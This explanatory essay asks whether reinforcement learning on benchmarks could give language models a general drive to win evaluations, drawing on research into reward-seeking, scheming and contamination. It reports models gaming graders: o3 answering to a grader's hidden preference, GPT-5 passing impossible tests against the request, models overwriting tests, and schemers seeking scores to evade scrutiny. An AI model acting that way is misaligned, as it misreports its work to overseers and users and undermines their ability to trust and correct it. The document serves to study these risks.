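# Could training on benchmarks give AI models a general drive to win evaluations?

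## What a drive to win evaluations would be, and how it differs from being good at tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to measure their systems, and leaderboards rank the systems by score. Many of the best-known leaderboards rank large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then write prose or code, or operate other software, on request. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and they use similar scores to help decide which version to release.

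The grader is whatever assigns the score. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes three kinds of grader: code, such as a set of software tests that pass or fail; language models that mark against written criteria; and humans. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard programming benchmark, uses code as its grader. It has 500 problems, each drawn from an issue reported in open-source software. The model gets the report and the unrepaired code but not the tests, and it solves the problem only if every test passes after its change.

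Scored tasks have also become central to how the leading companies train their models. One hypothesis is that a model trained this way learns a drive to win evaluations as well as how to do the tasks. This drive would be a general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and pursue it, including on tasks and graders that weren't in its training. High scores are poor evidence for such a drive, because a model can score well for several other reasons.

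### How models meet benchmarks

Developers train a language model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as a stage in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, gaining broad knowledge without being specialised for a particular task. Developers then train the model further to make it useful. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and behaviour that scores well becomes more likely.

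Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe how a round of RL works. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software uses the scores to adjust the numbers inside the model (its weights). Common methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt passes or every attempt fails. If the grader checks only the result, a correct program and a program that fools the tests receive the same score and the same reinforcement, because the procedure takes no account of why an attempt scored well. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2's training ended with RL of this type, using only tasks whose answers a program can check so that noise from a trained grader could not overwhelm the signal.

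Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, to be honest and to follow the company's rules, though this safety training does not always come neatly last. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) followed the open model OLMo 3 through twelve checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in its training. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% after pretraining to 3.9% in the finished model for ordinary instructions and 7.6% in the finished reasoning model. But a middle stage of training on preferred and rejected answers raised the share in both versions, and one earlier checkpoint was safer than either finished model.

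Benchmarks enter this process by four routes. The most direct is through the pretraining text, which can contain the test questions and their answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three models from three developers could each reproduce either the original human-written repair or exact wording from the problem description for some of the tasks. In one case, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not ask for. Its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers) continued: "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The recalled answer and the reasoning about the grader appeared within a few lines of each other, which suggests how hard it is to tell whether memory or attention to the grader explains a model's behavior.

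The same pretraining text contains a great deal of writing about benchmarks, such as papers, release announcements, and arguments over rankings. A model can learn from this writing that graders exist and that developers prize high scores, but it gets no practice at any task.

RL gives models practice on tasks like those in benchmarks. One of Barber and Denain's examples of a training task is to fix a bug in a code repository until the tests pass, which is nearly a SWE-bench problem. The firms that build such tasks sell them for both training and benchmarking, and an employee at one firm estimated that demand for training was 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. The interviewees ranked resistance to reward hacking, which means getting a high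 score in a way the task's designers did not intend, as the most important quality of a good environment.

Finally, developers choose among models by their scores. OpenAI released a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model after its offline evaluations generally looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked it, but the update flattered people. Because this selection acts on whole models, it can preserve a trait that raises scores even if no single training task rewarded it. Selection can also remove such a trait. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that developers who test a model on evaluations kept apart from training may catch a model that chases scores and change the training, so a trait that RL rewards may not survive into the released model.

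### The hypothesis and its rivals

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader internally and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. A model that earns high scores with no notion of a grader is not reward-seeking by this definition. The paper also treats reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given range of situations, since a model might try to please the user in ordinary chat and think about graders only on long technical tasks that resemble its training. To have a general drive to win evaluations, a model would have to be reward-seeking across a broad range of situations, including new tasks and new graders.

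The researchers give a small example from a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model that had not had safety training. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text attached to the request revealed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4. The researchers picked this transcript by hand, so it illustrates the trait but doesn't show how common it is.

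Reward hacking is different from reward-seeking, although the two often occur together. For example, an RL agent playing a boat-racing game went in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race. It hacked its reward with no concept of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives a modern equivalent in which a model has learned to mark difficult software tests as "skip" and does so by rote. Conversely, a reward-seeker may do exactly what the user wanted if the grader is thorough and honest. The team expects models with sophisticated and varied hacks to be reward-seekers more often than not, which is reasonable, but it means that a single cheat on a single test is weak evidence of reward-seeking.

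When a model scores well, there are four possible explanations other than a general drive to win evaluations. The most ordinary is that the model is good at the task and did what the user asked. It may also have seen the question in its training text, or practised on tasks so similar to the test that the score no longer measures broader ability. A third possibility is that the model is using a fixed shortcut that was rewarded in the past. Mallen and Shlegeris take seriously the possibility that a model could have a "kludge", a patchwork of narrow motives that together earn full reward. If developers use only a few kinds of grader, one motive for each kind might be enough, and on tasks like those in training the patchwork would look just like a general drive. The last explanation is that the model has a different goal and pursues good scores to protect it. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a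 model a schemer.

### Five models and one faulty test

Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts a list of names alphabetically, ignoring capital letters. The test runs the function on one list (anna, Ben, carla) and checks that the names come back in that order. Whoever wrote the test didn't notice that the list is already sorted, so a function that returns its input unchanged will pass.

Five models pass the test. The skilled model writes a correct sorting function because that was the request. The memorising model copies a correct one from its training text. The shortcut model habitually copies a test's expected answer into its code, so its function returns anna, Ben, carla whatever list it gets. The reward-seeking model reads the test, works out that doing nothing will pass, and writes a function that returns the list unchanged. The scheming model does the same, but it has a goal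 that its developers would train away if they noticed it, and it seeks a good score to avoid closer inspection.

The example is invented, but the fault is common. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. When it had engineers review the benchmark, they judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. An automated review put the figure at 4.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken in some way and withdraws the recommendation.

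All five models have the same score. They come apart only when something changes:

| Model | The test now also tries fresh, unsorted lists | The model learns that the grader rewards Z to A; the user still wants A to Z | The model knows there is no grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Sorts properly, passes | Sorts A to Z | Sorts A to Z |
| Memorising | Gives the remembered solution, passes | Gives the remembered solution, A to Z | Gives the remembered solution |
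| Shortcut | Returns anna, Ben, carla, fails | Returns anna, Ben, carla | Finds no answer to paste; makes an ordinary attempt |
| Reward-seeking | Sorts properly, passes | Sorts Z to A | Hard to predict: it has nothing to aim at |
| Scheming | Sorts properly, passes | Sorts Z to A while the score protects its goal | Serves its own goal, which may or may not involve sorting |

Fixing the test exposes only the shortcut model. The reward-seeking model behaves better after the fix, because honest work has become the way to pass. So when developers fix a grader and the cheating stops, the motive behind it may still be there.

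A more informative test is to make the model believe that the grader and the user want opposite things, because only reward-seeking and scheming models then change the direction of their behavior. That belief is hard to create through a prompt. When Højmark and colleagues described the grader's preference in the prompt, some models suspected a trap. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and submitted the code the user would have liked, and another model sided with the user because it thought graders would reward that. A model can therefore side with the user because it is seeking reward. The team's main experiments avoid this problem by instilling the belief through training.

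Removing the grader isn't a decisive test, because the hypothesis makes no firm prediction about what the reward-seeking model does once its target is gone. The model might get careless, or it might keep working for a grader it imagines. None of the three changes separates skill from memory. To do that, the examiner needs a new question, such as sorting the names by their last letter.

Evidence for a general drive would be behaviour that follows the model's beliefs about the grader, against the user's wishes, on work unlike the training tasks, such as an essay that another model marks or a conversation that a customer rates. If the model's behaviour followed those beliefs only on code with visible tests, that would be narrow reward-seeking. A trick that persists after it no longer earns reward and a score that collapses when the questions are reworded both count against the hypothesis. Thoughts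 about graders in the chain of thought are weak evidence by themselves because, as Højmark and colleagues note, a model may reason about the grader and then ignore the grader's preferences.

A model that works to the test may be trying to serve the user, since people who supply a test usually want their code to pass it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the written request, so any pass breaks the request and cannot be explained by skill. GPT-5, one of the strongest models of the time, passed 76% of one set of these impossible tasks, although its instructions put the request ahead of the tests. On a different, simpler set, it passed 92% under the loosest instructions, which told it to implement the request and pass all the tests, though it could not do both. It passed 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop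 and report any faulty test. The model may well have been confused about what people wanted under the loose wording, but the drop doesn't prove this, because a reward-seeker would also have stopped cheating if it took the stricter wording as a clue to what the grader would reward.

### Reward as an end or as a means

In the table, the reward-seeking and scheming models differ only when the grader is absent. Højmark and colleagues call the first case terminal reward-seeking, where the grader's approval is the final goal, and the second instrumental reward-seeking, where approval protects some other objective. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both, because in both cases the model's behaviour under oversight follows its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Scheming is therefore an alternative to the idea that models come to value winning for its own sake, but it is still a form of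 reward-seeking.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe an experiment, which they call an honest test, that might tell some of these motives apart. Developers make the model a believable offer of high reward for doing something harmful. A model that values reward for itself accepts, even knowing that its developers will then try to remove the tendency before release. A model that cares about keeping its influence after release refuses, to avoid revealing its motive. But a well-behaved model would refuse too, so developers can't tell from a refusal which of the two they have.

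## Why training on many scored tasks might favour seeking the score

When an attempt scores well, RL makes everything in it more likely, including the reasoning that came before the answer. If a model thinks about its grader in a few attempts, and those attempts score better than the rest, it will learn to think about graders more often, even though nobody set out to reward that. The case for a general drive to win evaluations also assumes that most habits help on only a few kinds of task, while attention to the score can help on any task that has one.

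The first half of this argument has a formula, which Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow from evolutionary biology. They give every answer a trait score *t* (say, 1 if the answer defers to the user and 0 if it doesn't). They then divide the answer's probability after a training step by its probability before, and call the ratio *w*. For any trait that a reader can see in the text, the average level of the trait changes by

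Change in trait = Cov(*w*, *t*)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. A trait therefore grows if training makes the answers that show it more likely, whether or not the trait caused the reward.

To test the formula, the researchers trained a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The formula closely matched the change in behaviour. Each question had four options, so a suggestion that was right half the time was better than a random guess. Following suggestions was therefore useful during training, and the model kept doing it when it no longer helped. A model that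 learns to pay attention to graders could likewise keep doing so where it isn't useful.

The formula doesn't predict which traits will go with high reward, and it gives a trait no way to grow unless some available answer shows it. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that no available answer showed never grew, even though it would have gone with high reward.

### The behavioral selection model

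In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris trace causes and effects to predict which motives will correlate with reward. Their basic unit is the cognitive pattern, meaning any computation inside the model that influences its actions. A simple example, which they borrow from the researcher Alex Turner, is a routine that grabs any rubbish that appears in the middle of the visual field. A motivation is a cognitive pattern that favours the actions the model expects to bring about a certain result.

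Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a mark from a reward model, a second model trained to judge answers. They draw this as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The agent's actions affect the test results and the mark, which together set the reward. The reward determines which patterns gain influence over the model the company finally deploys. That influence has further effects in the world, such as more paperclips, the field's stock example of an arbitrary long-term goal.

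We can judge how well a motivation would do in training by finding its target on the graph and checking whether pursuing that target increases the motivation's influence. An agent that cares only about passing correct tests loses points whenever a test is faulty. An agent that wants reward loses nothing, because every route to influence in this graph passes through reward. A sufficiently competent agent that wants paperclips also loses nothing, because it seeks reward in order to be deployed and make them.

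Whether training strengthens a motive can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose the agent wants a high number in the log file where the software records rewards. If it can raise the number only by passing tests, training strengthens that motive. But if it can edit the file without changing the reward that training uses, the edit earns no extra reward in training.

By this reasoning, a motive to do what developers intend is at a disadvantage wherever the grader is flawed. The size of the disadvantage depends on how often honest work scores worse than work aimed at the score. In the sorting example, all five models passed, so training on that test would not have favoured any of them. Score-seeking gains its advantage on tasks where honest work fails because the test is wrong or the problem is too hard.

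The graph doesn't favour reward-seeking over a kludge of narrow motives, since a good enough kludge also earns full reward. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that training on unfamiliar tasks does. When a model has no ready habit for a training task but can work out what would score well, RL strengthens the general pattern that worked it out. They compare this to learning from text, where a rule that helps predict many passages gets more reinforcement than the memory of one passage. The argument is weaker if training uses only a few kinds of grader.

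They also list influences other than reward, which they call implicit priors. A single goal that covers every situation may take less of the network to store than many narrow ones, which favours reward-seeking and scheming. Narrow habits are faster to run, which favours the kludge. A schemer that only has to earn reward in training might lose its unused long-term goal and become a plain reward-seeker. They think habits from pretraining also matter a lot, and that many current models finish RL without ever trying some hacks that would have earned reward.

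### Carlsmith's reward-seekers and Mallen's fitness-seekers

Much of this vocabulary comes from a 2023 report on scheming by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who sorted models that understand their own training into four classes by their goals. Training saints pursue the thing that training rewards. Models in the second class have learned a different goal and ignore the training process. Reward-on-the-episode seekers pursue the reward for its own sake, and schemers pursue it as a means to later power. Carlsmith calls the behaviour of the last two classes training-gaming.

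An episode is the set of actions that share a reward, so a model that seeks reward "on the episode" would care about its current test but not about its place on a leaderboard next month. An episode need not match a whole conversation. If developers give a separate reward for admitting mistakes, the confession is its own episode, and a reward-seeker might cheat on a task and then honestly report it.

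Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) that the case for reward-seeking applies equally to several neighbouring motives. He calls the whole family fitness-seekers, and it includes two variants besides Carlsmith's. One is a model that wants high return on each single action. In RL, the return of an action at step *t* is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

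G(*t*) = r(*t*) + γ·r(*t*+1) + γ²·r(*t*+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Developers usually give language models one reward at the end of a task. In that case every action has the same return, and this model behaves exactly like a reward-on-the-episode seeker.

The other variant seeks influence after release and will give up reward to get it. Benchmarks matter most to this variant because developers use them to decide which model to release. All three variants of fitness-seeking, which doesn't include rote tricks, could show up as a drive to win evaluations, and ordinary training does little to separate them.

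In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen describes fitness-seeking as a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. He thinks current models' misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

### Meinke's toy model

Whether the general motive beats the narrow habits depends on how fast each of them grows. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research built a simple mathematical model of that race in *Physics of RL* (2026). He sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds, depending on whether the model reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning. The expected reward on a task is

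R = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*l*

where *p* is the chance that an attempt is reward-seeking, *s* is the average reward of reward-seeking attempts, and *l* is the average reward of the others. Meinke calls *l* the local skill, because it stands for habits that work on one task and may not carry over to the next.

Training changes all three quantities. The model tracks each through its log-odds, which for *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On this scale 50% is zero, and however far training pushes, the probability stays between 0 and 1. If each log-odds moves in proportion to how much a small change in it would raise R, the rates are:

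- for the reward-seeking habit, *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*)
- for reward-seeking skill, *p*·*s*(1 − *s*)
- for local skill, (1 − *p*)·*l*(1 − *l*)

The first rate is the covariance between reward-seeking and reward, so the toy model rests on the same principle as the formula of Soubki and colleagues. This rate is positive only while reward-seeking attempts score better than the others. Under the other two rates, a skill improves only through the attempts that use it, so if 1% of attempts are reward-seeking, reward-seeking skill gets 1% of the practice.

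Meinke also lets the two skills differ in learnability, a multiplier on how fast each improves. Reward-seeking can then win on a single task if it starts ahead and local skill improves too slowly to catch up, or if the two start level and reward-seeking improves much faster.

Transfer between tasks also matters. An update on one task moves the same quantity on other tasks, though by less if the tasks are dissimilar. Suppose there are N identical tasks and a fraction *c* of each update carries over to every other task. The quantity then changes 1 + *c*(N − 1) times as fast as it would without transfer. If the reward-seeking habit carries over and local skill doesn't, adding tasks speeds up only the habit. Above some number of tasks, which Meinke calls the critical diversity, reward-seeking prevails over local skill.

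### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers to show how the equations behave. The starting chance of reward-seeking is *p* = 0.01, the success rates are *s* = 0.6 and *l* = 0.4, and both skills are equally learnable.

On one task, the chance of reward-seeking initially rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.00198. Local skill rises at 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.2376, which is 120 times as fast. By the time local skill has risen from 0.4 to 0.6, reward-seeking no longer has an advantage, and its chance has grown only from 1% to about 1.003%. That chance then falls as local skill rises above 0.6.

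If the habit transfers fully between tasks and nothing else does, its rate equals that of local skill at 120 tasks. An equal rate at the start isn't enough for the habit to win, however, because local skill is still closing the gap.

| Tasks | What transfers fully | Starting rate of the habit | Starting rate of local skill | Outcome for reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0.00198 | 0.2376 | Barely rises, then falls |
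| 120 | The habit only | 0.2376 | 0.2376 | Rises to less than 2% of attempts, then falls |
| 120 | The habit and reward-seeking skill | 0.2376 | 0.2376 | Takes over |
| 120 | Everything, including local skill | 0.2376 | 28.512 | Same as for one task, only faster |

If only the habit transfers, reward-seeking takes over after roughly 300 tasks. If only a tenth of each update to the habit carries over, its rate catches up at 1,191 tasks instead of 120. The starting chance, *p*, matters just as much. With these success rates and full transfer of the habit, the catch-up point is 1.2/*p* tasks, or 1,200 tasks for a starting chance of 0.1%.

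Meinke found a similar relationship in simulations of up to 10,000 tasks that differed from one another. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more tasks it needed, and the relationship was close to a straight line on a log-log plot. These results assume that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skill. Meinke calls several of his assumptions strong and unrealistic and offers the model as a source of hypotheses. His main hypothesis is that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely.

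### Do ordinary skills transfer as well?

The last row of the table is the most damaging to the hypothesis. If local skill transfers as well as the reward-seeking habit does, adding tasks does not change the outcome in the version with identical tasks. Plenty of evidence shows that ordinary skills do transfer.

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports experiments that trained agents on one set of tasks and then moved them to another. The transfer gap shrank towards zero as the first set included more layouts and arrangements of objects. Diversity also improved transfer in a second domain with continuous movement. So the variety that helps reward-seeking in Meinke's model can also help agents develop genuine skill.

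Similarly, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* reports that RL substantially improves language models' performance on unfamiliar tasks that recombine familiar steps, and attributes this to reusable components of reasoning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a theory in which RL selects among reasoning strategies, and practice on one question helps with another when the two share features.

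*Breaking Barriers* (2025) found limits to how well gains from RL transfer. It compared open models before and after RL, and also trained models on a single domain and tested them on others. The gains were large on tasks like those in training, but they were inconsistent elsewhere and could vanish on domains that required a different kind of reasoning. A motive could still carry over where skill doesn't. But a model also learns a habit of reasoning about graders in particular settings, and that habit might fail to transfer to the same domains as the skill. Meinke's argument depends on how much further the habit transfers than the skill, which none of these studies measured.

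A reply to *Physics of RL* points out that "local skill" is a misleading name for everything that isn't reward-seeking, since arithmetic transfers to many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. A model might become good at planning, checking its work and reading instructions closely, all of which raise *l* on many tasks. Diverse training would then produce a generally capable model with little left to gain by thinking about graders.

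### What it costs to think about the grader

Another point in the reply that brings up arithmetic is that the argument should account for the extra reasoning reward-seeking takes. A model that knows a grader rewards working code still has to write the code, so it needs most of the ordinary skill anyway. If reasoning about the grader adds little to that skill, training might remove the extra reasoning. Meinke himself says that reward-seeking is always advantageous only if the model is intelligent enough, the reward can be inferred, and long reasoning isn't penalized.

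Reward-seeking's dependence on ordinary skill can also help it. Meinke's equations keep local skill and reward-seeking skill separate, so practice at the task does nothing for reward-seeking attempts. He notes that in a more realistic version, these attempts would benefit from local skill, and reward-seeking would win more easily. In the illustration, local skill won by catching up while reward-seeking skill stayed the same, which couldn't happen if every improvement in local skill also improved reward-seeking skill. The outcome would then depend on whether the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs reward-seeking's remaining advantage, which is largest on tasks with exploitable graders.

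Reward-seeking may not be a single trait. A model may look for gaps in software tests, guess at the taste of a reward model, and try to please a human reader. These could be three separate habits or one general drive. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives some reason to expect separate habits. It found in experiments that RL can train a model to use different strategies it saw in pretraining for different problems. A model could similarly learn to reason about graders when it sees a test file and to ignore them in conversation.

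### Turner's objection

Turner disagrees more fundamentally with this line of thought, arguing that a model shaped by reward doesn't necessarily want reward. In his account, a reward signal works much like a setting for how strongly each example changes the model's weights. The patterns this creates in the model needn't have anything to do with reward. His rubbish-grabbing routine grows stronger because it earned reward, but the routine is only about rubbish.

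A well-known experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues fits this view. They trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game, rewarding it when it succeeded. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right rather than to seek the coin or the reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its developers didn't intend.

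Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, study the same problem on a larger scale, in agents that learn one or more tasks in sequence. They examined more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting behaviour in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Features that stood out were a major influence on that behaviour. If this carries over to language models, a model could learn to pursue a visible test file or a stated scoring rule, while a hidden grader might have much less effect.

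Unlike the coin agent, which had no idea what a grader was, a language model has read about tests, rewards and benchmarks before RL begins. Some of its attempts may therefore already include reasoning like "work out what scores well, then do it", and reward could reinforce that pattern like any other. Turner's objection is a reason not to presume that training by reward produces a wish for reward, but it doesn't rule out that outcome. Whether it happens depends a good deal on how often such reasoning appears at the start of RL.

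Reward-seeking may appear very rarely, and like reward hacking, it has to appear in some attempts before training can strengthen it. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers tried many versions of RL on coding tasks with exploitable graders. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a general "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model happens to try early on can affect which solution it ends up with. A model that is penalised for a clumsy first cheat might never try a subtler one that would have been rewarded.

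So the theory allows for different results in different training runs. Reasoning about graders grew during the training of OpenAI's o3, whereas *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect of RL on reward-seeking in the open model Olmo 3. To find out why results differ, Meinke proposes building small test cases in which researchers can set the starting chance and the advantage of reward-seeking. They would first train on single tasks and measure how far the habit and the skills carry over, then check whether training on several tasks together lets reward-seeking become dominant from a lower starting chance. In December 2026, he and colleagues published Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

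## What models absorb from test questions and from writing about leaderboards

How much RL strengthens a model's habit of thinking about the grader depends partly on how often the model does this before RL starts. After pretraining, a model has learned only from text, so any such habit must come from that text.

Test questions, and material that resembles them, give a model practice. Papers, announcements and stories about AI tell it how AI systems behave.

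### Practice on test-like tasks

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much practice can improve benchmark scores. They define "training on the test task" as using knowledge of the tests during training without using the test questions themselves. For example, a developer might mix question-and-answer exercises into the pretraining text, or choose the text by how well it improves benchmark scores.

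They compared 56 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. To allow for the models' different sizes, they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

The researchers compared the accuracy of models trained after November 2023 with that of older models, adjusting for the amount of computation used in pretraining. Their calculation accounted for the score from guessing alone, the point at which scores start to rise above it, and how fast they rise after that. For the same computation, the newer models led by an average of 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same practice, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples or 600,000 maths examples. The lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, too little to distinguish from chance.

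The researchers also reproduced the lead among older models, where those given practice beat those without it by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Changing the format wouldn't have helped a model that had only memorised the answers, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

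These models date from 2024 or earlier, but Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found something similar in models trained for mathematical reasoning. They trained each model further with RL, first on one question with a known answer and then on the benchmark's own questions, treating the model's most common answer as correct. Before this extra training, math-trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter model led the original by 27 points on average. Afterwards the lead almost vanished, except that DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, stayed ahead.

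Gains from practice can also be very narrow. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on reworded test questions. Scores rose on other questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks, as one would expect if the models had picked up that benchmark's peculiarities.

None of these studies tested whether models have a drive to win evaluations, so they can't rule one out. They do show that a model can gain 20 points or more on a benchmark for reasons that don't require such a drive.

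### Developers who compete for a ranking

Developers want their models to score well on benchmarks, and some methods tune the pretraining text to the tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one that scores a sample of 10 million web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, then trains a classifier to pick out similar documents from the whole collection. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the questions, so the method can steer a model towards a benchmark without showing it the answers.

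Competition is most visible on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where the public compares two anonymous models' answers and votes for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. The Arena let a few companies do this and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

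Picking the best of several scores inflates a ranking even if the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Only the second kind of choice can affect how a released model behaves. Choosing whichever of two identical copies scored higher by chance improves the developer's ranking but doesn't change the model.

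Training on the Arena's own data has a more direct effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This may be partly because users often send the Arena requests identical or very similar to those of earlier months. The models could therefore have learned what Arena users ask and what they like without any notion of a leaderboard.

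A company can even raise its model's rank without changing the model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that voting strategically, choosing prompts well and entering irrelevant extra models could together lift a model by up to 45 places in rankings of this type. A high rank can therefore reflect a company's wish to win without being evidence that the model has the same wish.

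### Why descriptions of AI might matter

A model could still pick up a wish to win from what it reads about AI. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes one way this might happen. To predict text well in pretraining, a model has to learn to predict what many different characters would say and do. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If the model has read that AI assistants behave in a certain way, it may expect the Assistant to behave that way too, and answer accordingly.

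Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated. So a description alone can teach a model to act differently in tests. But type hints are harmless, and the documents named both the model and the exact behaviour.

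### Training on documents about reward hacking

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tried the same thing with cheating in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles and papers written as if a chosen claim were true. Højmark and colleagues use this method to measure reward-seeking, and *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* uses it to teach models about hacks before RL.

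Hu and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. In one, Claude puts the user's intent above all else and never reward-hacks. In the other, Claude wants above all to maximise its reward and hacks whenever it can. Both sets discussed reinforcement learning and reward hacking at length, with similar vocabulary, and neither contained examples of a hack. The sets were large, at 92 million and 150 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), though most of the effect appeared within the first 59 million.

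The main test used invented office-style tasks that tempted the model to cut corners, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. On these tasks, the share of answers that a second model judged to be reward hacking changed as follows:

| Model | Before the documents | After "Claude never hacks" | After "Claude always hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, a small Claude model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
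| Largest model in a separate series | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |

The pattern had exceptions. The pro-hacking documents had no such effect on the second-largest model in the series, and the anti-hacking documents did not reduce hacking in the smallest, whose responses were often off-task anyway. Some of the criteria were also loose, so an honest answer could count as a hack if its language was pretentious.

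The models' private reasoning changed more sharply. In Haiku, the share of answers with reasoning about maximising reward rose from 0.1% to 4.5% after the pro-hacking documents. The anti-hacking documents also raised it slightly, to 0.3%, so a document can apparently make a model think more about reward while making it cheat less. The increase may have occurred because some of the anti-hacking documents explained that following the user's intent is the best way to get reward.

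The researchers then gave Haiku a light round of RL that rewarded only the format of its answers, and tested it on two more tasks. When users described their own politics and asked political questions, the model trained on the pro-hacking documents more often gave the answer the user would like. It also tried to overwrite the tests that graded its Python code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained without the documents, and succeeded in 0.03% of cases. The documents affected behavior on quite different tasks, although cheating on code was extremely rare.

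Realistic further training removed most of these effects. The team tried supervised training on example conversations, and RL for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Test overwriting fell to zero or nearly zero. The extra deception disappeared in every version but one, where deceptive reasoning still rose from 0.1% to 1.5%. Reward hacking showed slight increases after every kind of training, some small enough to be noise. A company would normally apply both kinds in sequence, which the researchers expected to weaken the effects further.

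### Varying what a model reads from the start

Hu and colleagues trained models on their documents after pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most writing about AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, about misbehaving AI for one and well-behaved AI for the other. These documents made up about 1% of the text.

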